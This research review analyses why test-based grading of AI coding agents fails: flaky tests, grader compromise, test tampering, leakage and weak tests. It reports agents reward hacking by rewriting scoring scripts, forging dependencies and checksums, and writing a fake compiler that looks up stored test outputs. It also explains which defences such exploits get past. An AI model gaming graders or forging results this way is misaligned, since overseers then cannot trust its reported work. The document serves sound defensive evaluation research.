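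Test order matters more in Python, where Gruber and colleagues attribute 59% of the 7,571 flaky tests they found to dependence on order. Typically one test changes some shared state and a later test fails because of it. Reruns in the same order repeat the same result, so they never reveal the dependence. If the failed test is retried alone, it passes because the test that changed the state hasn't run. If the candidate's own code leaves the bad state behind, the retry hides a real bug.

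Retrying immediately is also a poor way to get independent results. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) analysed 810 flaky tests from 24 Java projects and found that 75% of them belonged to clusters that tended to fail together, with an average of 13.5 tests per cluster. A shared cause such as a slow server may well last for minutes, so a retry a few seconds later is likely to hit the same problem.

A team should therefore spread its reruns over at least two machines, several test orders and different times of day. Ten runs spread this way can reveal more than 100 on one machine, as with the Django patches that passed every run on one host and failed every run on another. When results split like that, someone has to find out which environment is wrong instead of taking a vote, since the vote would depend on how many runs came from each machine.

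### Screening tasks before use

Makers of benchmarks and training environments can do most of their repetition in advance, by rerunning the reference solution. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) runs the suite three times and excludes any test whose result changes. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) requires a task's tests to give the right results before and after the reference patch in eight reruns. *SWE-sweep* (2026) requires the existing tests to pass ten times out of ten, and the hidden tests to do the same with the reference fix in place. By the table above, a test that fails 5% of the time would pass these checks 86%, 66% and 60% of the time respectively, so they remove the worst tests but leave many moderately flaky ones.

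The remaining flakiness harms some training methods more than others. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) return a coding agent to an earlier decision, have it try a different action, and use the difference between the two final verdicts as the reward signal for the original action. If both attempts produce sound patches and each passes 95% of the time, the verdicts differ in 9.5% of comparisons. In those cases, training would reward or penalize the original action purely by chance. The method uses only tasks that pass a consistency check over three reruns.

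A screen also has to establish that tests fail without the fix. In *REAP*, Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from real requests to a coding assistant at Meta. Their early version ran each candidate test once on the old code and kept the ones that failed. Some had failed only because of timeouts or infrastructure errors, so they later passed even with an empty patch, which inflated the models' scores.

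The revised pipeline first excludes tests known to be flaky, then runs each remaining test three times on the old code. The first two runs are warm-ups, because early runs often fail while the system is setting up the sandbox. The pipeline keeps a test only if the third run fails and its log doesn't match a known pattern of temporary failure.

This is still a decision based on one run, though a better-prepared one. Requiring all three runs to fail would be stricter and would exclude almost no valid tests, since a test that really depends on the fix fails every time without it.

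Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, published in July 2026, describes screening on a much larger scale. The company ran reference solutions in fresh sandboxes, retried failures up to ten times, and also ran tasks with no edits to find those that pass without a fix. It kept 4,522 of 4,578 tasks in one collection but only 2,232 of 4,703 in another. But if one pass in eleven attempts is enough to keep a task, the screening will almost always keep a task whose reference solution passes only half the time, and training will then penalise correct work half the time. For some collections, Prime Intellect also ran a second, independent check and removed tasks with inconsistent results.

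Ding and colleagues point out that screening changes what the remaining tasks represent. The 56 tasks dropped from the first collection mostly involved timing-sensitive or network-sensitive tests of aiohttp and tornado, two Python networking libraries. Training on the remaining tasks gives a model less practice with asynchronous code, and scores on them are weaker evidence of how well a model handles such code.

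### Quarantining flaky tests

Quarantine is the counterpart of screening in an ordinary codebase. The team removes a flaky test from the required set until someone repairs it, though they often keep running it for information. This immediately stops the test from causing false rejections, but the gate no longer checks any behavior that only that test covered.

In 10,000 consecutive Chromium builds, covering about nine months of work, Haben and colleagues found that tests that were flaky at other times revealed more than a third of regression faults. They counted a failure as a fault only if it persisted through every rerun, so intermittent bugs would add to that share. They also tried models that predict which tests are flaky. Of the tests these models flagged, 99.2% were flaky, but following the predictions would have meant dismissing 76.2% of the failures that revealed faults.

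Judging each failure separately is therefore better than ignoring every failure of a flaky test. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) found that flaky failures are often very repetitive, so it is reasonable to retry a test when its failure message matches those of known flaky failures. An unfamiliar message from the same test is worth investigating.

Automatic quarantine gives an agent another way to remove a test. If the system drops any test that gives mixed results, a patch can get a test dropped by making it fail intermittently, without changing the test file. A safer system quarantines a test only after it has given mixed results on the code from before the candidate patch, and sets a deadline for repairing the test.

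### False passes that repeat

Repeating a test run helps only when the result can vary. A compromised grader usually gives the same result every time, since a configuration file that turns failures into passes does so on every run. A weakened assertion also passes each time. Repetition can therefore lower *a* but not the compromise rate *c* in the earlier formula for false acceptance, *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*. With *c* at 5% and *q* at 0.10, a single run accepts 14.5% of defective candidates, a majority of five accepts 5.8%, and the all-pass rule accepts 5.001%.

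A long series of passes can be evidence against the candidate. A sound candidate with *p* = 0.95 passes all of five runs 77% of the time, but one that controls the verdict passes every time. If half of all candidates are defective, the chance that a candidate is sound is 86.8% after one pass and 94.4% after three, but then falls to 87.8% after 20 consecutive passes and 61% after 50. By then the user probably feels much surer than after three. If a suite normally fails one run in twenty but never fails for one particular candidate, that is worth investigating, although the candidate may have fixed the flaky test.

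Tests that check too little cause the same problem without any cheating. The first table assumed that every defective candidate passes 10% of its runs. If one defective candidate in ten passes every run and the other nine always fail, the average pass rate is still 10%, but all three rules accept 10% of the defective candidates. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive suggests that real verdicts are closer to this second case, since only two of 1,929 evaluations gave mixed results on a normally equipped machine.

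The pipeline in *MiMo-V2.6* uses the eight reruns to check stability, and separately examines agents' patches and logs to find out how the agents obtained their rewards. Rerunning a reference solution can't reveal reward hacking, because the reference solution doesn't attack the grader. Prime Intellect has seen agents hack rewards in its own training runs, and plans to move grading into separate sandboxes.

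Repetition catches exploits that work only some of the time, such as one that depends on winning a race with the grader. Under the all-pass rule with five runs, an exploit that works half the time earns a reward about 3% of the time, while one that always works earns it every time. Training therefore favours reliable exploits, which repetition can't detect.

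## Which defence covers which failure, and what none of them covers

The table shows which of the six failures each of the three defences covers if a team has built it well. That means the independent environment keeps the comparison and the expected answers away from the candidate's running code, the grader restores every frozen file before it runs anything, and the repeated runs take place on several machines at different times.

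| Failure | Independent environment | Frozen tests | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader compromise | Covered: the candidate's code never handles the comparison or the verdict | Not covered: an early exit leaves the test files intact | Not covered: a reliable bypass works on every run |
| Test tampering | Partly: edits on the agent's machine stay there, but a patch can carry edited tests into the grader | Covered: the grader overwrites the edits | Not covered: a weakened assertion passes every time |
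| Test leakage | Partly: the agent can't read tests that exist only on the grading machine, but it can look for public copies | Not covered: a recorded test file may be public | Not covered: each extra verdict the agent sees reveals a little more |
| Flakiness | Partly: a fresh container removes leftover state, but not races or random inputs | Not covered: an unchanged flaky test is still flaky | Partly: a majority vote absorbs occasional failures, but runs that share a cause agree with one another |
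| Drift | Partly: pinned packages stay the same, but host machines and outside services change | Partly: the list of required tests stays the same, but the environment can change | Partly: runs on other machines and dates can reveal it, while runs in one place can't |
| Weak tests | Not covered: a clean machine runs the same incomplete tests | Not covered: freezing keeps the gaps in place | Not covered: the tests miss the same defect every time |

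Only two of the eighteen cells are fully covered. Without the boundary inside the grader, grader compromise would be only partly covered. No defence fully covers leakage, because much of the remedy belongs on the agent's own machine.

### Switching two protections on and off

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) directly tested whether one protection can substitute for another. Their agents did machine-learning tasks, such as improving a model that predicts credit risk, recognises images or judges the sentiment of a sentence. Each agent worked in a folder with the training script, the data and the script that calculates the score, and by default it could read or edit all of them. The score is a number rather than a pass or fail, but an agent can still falsify it by rewriting the scoring script (grader compromise) or by letting the training script read the test data (leakage).

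One protection calculates the score with an untouched copy of the scoring code from outside the folder. The other blocks access to the test data during training. Atinafu and Cohen tried all four combinations, with scripted attacks that used both routes and with two ordinary agents told only to improve the score.

| Protection | Scripted attacks on the scoring that succeeded | Scripted leaks that succeeded | Ordinary agents' episodes with a falsified score |
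|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Trusted scoring | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| No access to test data | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results were the same for both language models, with 120 scripted and 240 ordinary episodes per model in each row. The zeros are nearly guaranteed by the design, because trusted scoring discards whatever the agent's script reported. The more informative result is that neither protection helped at all against the attack the other one addresses.

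The 50% is harder to interpret because Atinafu and Cohen don't report the two ordinary agents separately. Both ran equally often, so one agent could have edited the scoring script every time and the other never. Atinafu and Cohen logged no attempt by either agent to read the test data, though their logs can miss reads by a separate process.

Trusted scoring raised the median running time by 25% to 31% for the ordinary agents. Both protections together added only about 2% for a control agent that changed nothing. The overhead differs partly because ordinary agents run the evaluation more often, so it will vary with how an agent works.

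The models were TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and a Qwen chat model with 7 billion. Both are far weaker than current coding agents, and three machine-learning tasks are a narrow sample, so the 50% is weak evidence about agents in use today. The experiment also does not cover edited tests, flakiness or drift.

### How the defences interfere

An isolated grader can reject sound patches because it lacks the packages they need, as happened with the Go patches. But grading in the agent's own container also causes false rejections. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro from Scale AI and Reflection AI. In a side study that graded in the agent's container, 13 attempts failed because the agent had rebuilt a component with one version of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript, and the grader used another. A fresh container would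 presumably have prevented these failures.

Blocking the network can lead agents to cheat in a new way. When agents in the same project couldn't download a dependency, some forged one. Gemini 3.8 Flash invented checksum entries or edited the shared package cache in three tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and a model called Inkling each forged a package version. All of these forgeries passed in the agent's container and failed in a clean one, because the forged files weren't part of the patch. A forgery inside the patch, such as an imitation of the missing library, would still reach the clean grader, so Dan and colleagues also search the patches for signs of forgery.

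Freezing can reject sound code if the grader does it incompletely. In a task from Flipt, every correct patch updates a sample configuration file that the hidden tests also change. The old grader tried to apply the tests' changes on top of the agent's version, could not, and recorded a fail. This kind of conflict caused 44 failed runs across two models. The repaired grader restores the file first. It also restores other test data that an agent has modified, except in six tasks whose reference solutions change such data.

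Complete restoration preserves wrong tests along with right ones. In one task, the description said that a function receives one type of object, but the hidden test passed it another. Dan and colleagues never changed a hidden test to match a description, so they discarded this task. Benchmark developers can discard a task, but a company with a wrong test in its merge gate has to correct it, and every sound candidate fails until it does.

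Repeated runs give defective code more chances to pass by luck if one pass is enough for acceptance, and they reveal more about the hidden tests if the agent sees each result. They also conflict with pinning, because a team can detect drift only by varying something that pinning keeps fixed.

### Sound gate, defective code

A pass can still be wrong when all these defences work, so that the grader is uncompromised, the tests are the intended ones and a rerun would give the same verdict. *TestJack* shows how often this can happen. Its auditing agent lists the task's requirements, identifies those the official tests don't check, and writes new tests for the ones the candidate solution seems to violate. A new test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the candidate fails it. Another agent, judging from the task description alone, then discards tests for behaviour the task doesn't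 require.

*TestJack* refuted 1,545 (34.4%) of 4,487 passing attempts by Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Each refuted attempt violated a requirement that the description either stated or only implied. The audit ignores an implied requirement if more than half of the models missed it, on the grounds that the description was unclear.

One refuted candidate was for Navidrome, a music server. The task was to record every album's image files, which required a new column in the database. The candidate's code used the column but never created it. The code passed because the only required test checks that scanning a folder finds a file called `cover.jpg`, and doesn't use the database.

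In a task from Open Library, a catalogue of books, a function had to move readers' notes between works and report how many it couldn't move because of a conflict. The AI-written function always reported one, and it passed because the test contains exactly one conflict. The grader restored the original test file, but the agent hadn't edited any tests, and rerunning them would give the same pass every time. This may have been an honest misreading, since the task description mentions "one failure" in an example.

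The share of passes that the audit refuted varies widely between benchmarks. The last column of the table shows refuted attempts as a share of all defective ones, counting every failed attempt as defective.

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Passes that the audit refuted | Defective attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 26.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 23.8% |
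| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 23.5% |
| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | 55 | 18.2% | 25.0% |
| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | 28 | 53.6% | 22.7% |
| All | 4,487 | 34.4% | 26.1% |

On every benchmark, about a quarter of the defective attempts passed. By this measure, the tests of SWE-bench Verified are no better than the others. Fewer of its passes are false mainly because the model tested there produced defective attempts less often. The overall 34.4% also depends on the mix of benchmarks, since DeepSWE supplied 80% of the refuted attempts. Without it, the figure would be 18.6%.

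A quarter is a rough estimate because it relies on a language model's reading of the requirements and on the reference solution being right. It may be too low, since some failed attempts were probably sound and the audit must miss some defects.

Still, it is far from the 1% assumed for the slip-through rate *a* in the earlier calculations. In the example of 10,000 candidates, half of them defective, only 76.8% of passes are sound if *a* is 25% and the compromise rate is 5%. Securing the gate completely would raise that to 79.2%, while perfect tests would raise it to 95%. With *a* at 1%, securing the gate helped far more than improving the tests. The priority therefore depends on how good the tests already are. On these benchmarks, the tests are a bigger problem than the gate.

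Running a project's full test suite is an easy way to close some gaps. Navidrome's repository already had tests that fail on the defective candidate, but the benchmark didn't run them. SWE-bench has the same weakness, because it runs only the test files that the original fix changed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* reran the passing patches of three older tools against every test file in the project, and 7.8% of them failed. A team that already has a full suite needs only extra computing time to add this check, provided it has dealt with its flaky tests.

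### Larger programs

The SWE-bench tasks are mostly small changes to existing software. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents write 30 whole programs, from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The visible tests check one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine those features as a user would, without adding requirements beyond the specification.

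Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on every task. According to the abstract, the gap between their visible and held-out pass rates grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The analysis gives 27 points and applies to the 90th percentile, so it describes how the bad cases get worse, not a typical run. Code size also predicts the gap only loosely (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000 lines.

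Zhao and colleagues call this the "reward hacking gap", but they found few deliberate exploits. More often, an agent had built features that didn't work together. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for joining tables and the code for grouping rows didn't share information about columns.

In one exploit, the agent wrote a 2,900-line C "compiler" that recognised the visible test programs and looked up their stored outputs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure ranked versions by their scores on the visible tests, so it kept the fake compiler and discarded the real one.

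Adding visible tests that combine features cut the gap for the SQL database from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points, and results changed little on several tasks.

A large suite can also miss a whole kind of requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote another C compiler, of 186,000 lines, under continuous human supervision. It passes the GCC torture suite, a set of more than 900 programs that developers use to check production compilers. It also passed 97.8% of the visible *SpecBench* tests, but only 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures came from programs that a compiler should refuse, such as one with a `break` statement outside any loop. The torture suite checks that valid programs run correctly, so nothing had required the compiler to reject invalid ones.

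### What maintainers would merge

METR compared SWE-bench's grader with the judgement of maintainers, which it stands in for. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests and, for comparison, 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. They said whether they would merge each one, and METR didn't tell them which came from a model. They accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes.

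METR therefore divides the maintainers' merge rates by 68%, so a model's 34% becomes 50%. Even after this adjustment, the merge rate was about 24 percentage points below the grader's pass rate. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the grader.

That half is not a defect rate. Some patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, but others were only verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and those can still be sound. The maintainers also knew that the patches had passed the tests, which may have made them more lenient, as it did most of the reviewing models in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

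The study covers models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and did not let them revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems, so newer agents may well do better. But the gap was large enough to change conclusions about ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed half of the tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the grader, but half of those that take about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers.

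### Tests that reject correct code

METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that the grader had rejected, and they found a valid patch for only 1 of the 27 issues involved. Human reviewers had already screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests, which probably helps keep that number low. OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro found many more problems.

An automated filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken. In a parallel review, five software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken. The two results are 27.4% and 34.1% of the benchmark, hence the estimate of about 30%. The estimate could be low, because tasks that the filter missed got no detailed review.

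OpenAI sorts the faults into four types. Overly strict tests require details that the task never specified, so they reject working code. Underspecified prompts leave out something that the tests require and a solver couldn't reasonably infer, and misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour. These three faults cause false rejections, while low-coverage tests let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents chose it in 4.1%, so the agents were considerably worse at noticing what a test leaves out.

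OpenAI explains that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution.

In one task from Vuls, a security scanner, the program has to list the applications on a Mac even when it can't read their names. Some models followed the instructions and reported `Sample.app`, but the hidden test expected `Sample`. No model had passed this task in the original benchmark. After Dan and colleagues added a sentence specifying that the name should omit the extension, all five systems they checked solved the task.

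The engineers repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks in this way, 141 of them mainly because the tests required something unstated. Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remain. That is good evidence that the tests no longer reject much sound code, but it doesn't show how much defective code they accept. The engineers discarded 33 tasks for insufficient tests and, with one small exception, wrote no new tests. *TestJack* had refuted 29.2% of the passes on the original benchmark. Tasks and attempts aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that many gaps in the tests are hard to see until defective code passes.

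### The case for adaptive tests

An adaptive test is one that its author writes after seeing the candidate. *TestJack* provides the best evidence for adaptive tests by comparing its audit with SWE-ABS, a method that strengthens each task's tests in advance. On three benchmarks, SWE-ABS found 9.9% of the defective passes that the full audit had found. A reduced version of the audit, which studies a few candidates per task and reruns the resulting tests on all the others, found 72.4%. Many defects depend on how a particular candidate works, so a test author who hasn't seen it is unlikely to anticipate them.

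Based on the published costs, the full audit works out to about $9 per passing attempt and the cheaper version to about $1.40. At a merge gate, $9 is small next to the cost of a developer's time, but it is prohibitive for a training run with millions of attempts. The cheaper version has a serious drawback for such a run, because the full audit agreed with only 49% of the cheaper version's refutations.

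Much of that disagreement comes from unclear descriptions. One DeepSWE task asks for a flag that shows whether a text window is following its newest entries, but the description doesn't say what the flag should be when automatic scrolling is off. The reference solution reports false in that case, while all 30 passing candidates reported true. A test based on the reference would have rejected all 30 for a reasonable choice.

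*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews other cases in which new tests introduce errors. The SWE-ABS developers inspected the tests they had added to SWE-bench Verified and found that 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests tied to details of the reference solution. They revised or removed those tests.

AI models can write faulty tests without noticing. *VerifierBench* (2026) studies programs that models write to check other agents' work. One of these programs treated a missing optional argument as empty, although the documentation gives it a default value. The model had tested its checker, but every correct solution it tried supplied the argument, so the mistake never showed, and more tests of that sort wouldn't have revealed it.

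*SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures both kinds of error, using 619 tasks and, as Wu and colleagues report, 82,579 candidate patches. The best system wrote tests that distinguished the buggy program from the repaired one on 59% of the tasks. Its tests also accepted every correct patch in the sample and rejected every incorrect one on only 9% of the tasks. This standard is strict, since one wrong verdict fails the task, and the benchmarks' official tests determine which patches count as correct. Still, checking the new tests against the reference solution alone would clearly have made them look much better than they were.

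Whether such errors are tolerable depends on how many of the passes are defective. Suppose an audit catches three quarters of the defective passes and wrongly rejects one sound pass in ten. In the earlier example, with *a* at 25% and no compromise, it would raise the share of passes that are sound from 79% to 93%, but it would also reject 475 sound candidates. On SWE-bench Verified, by *TestJack*'s counts, the same audit would remove about 46 defective passes and 74 sound ones. That trade might be acceptable for a merge gate if developers can appeal, but probably not for a leaderboard.

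Adaptive tests also stop being independent once the agent can use them to revise its code. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet revised its patches using generated tests. Before the revisions, 50 of the 229 patches that passed the generated tests failed the hidden ones (22%). Afterwards, 64 of 251 did (25%). More patches passed the hidden tests after the revisions, but passing the generated tests had become slightly weaker evidence that a patch would pass the hidden ones.

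### The case for human review, and its price

The maintainers in METR's study noticed things that no test in the gate checked for. They also rejected a third of the human fixes, which shows that their reviews were noisy. In another study that Wu and colleagues review, five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118.

Reviewers' time is also scarce, and AI-written code seems to take up more of it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked developers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed its automated checks. For all eight types of change, more respondents gave the AI-written version a lower rating than a higher one. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 146 rated it lower and 21 rated it higher. That caution is reasonable given how often passes are wrong, but it means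 faster code generation shifts work onto reviewers. It could also lead them to reject sound code because an AI wrote it, which is a reason to hide the author, as METR did.

A person can judge a single behaviour faster than a whole patch, so it makes sense to have an agent search for a failing test and a person decide whether the task required the behaviour it checks. Even then, the answer is often unclear. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* examined 77 passing patches using tests that showed how each one differed from the reference solution. By Wu and colleagues' count, it found 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not determine whether the other 51 were correct.

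Testing can't settle such cases, because nobody has said what the program should do. Dan and colleagues dealt with this before grading. When they rewrote a task's description after an audit, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, had to write a solution from the new text alone. They kept the rewrite only if that solution passed the hidden tests. The 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the review, about two hours for each of the 200 tasks the audits had flagged. A software team could check its own task descriptions the same way, but it would have to implement each task twice.
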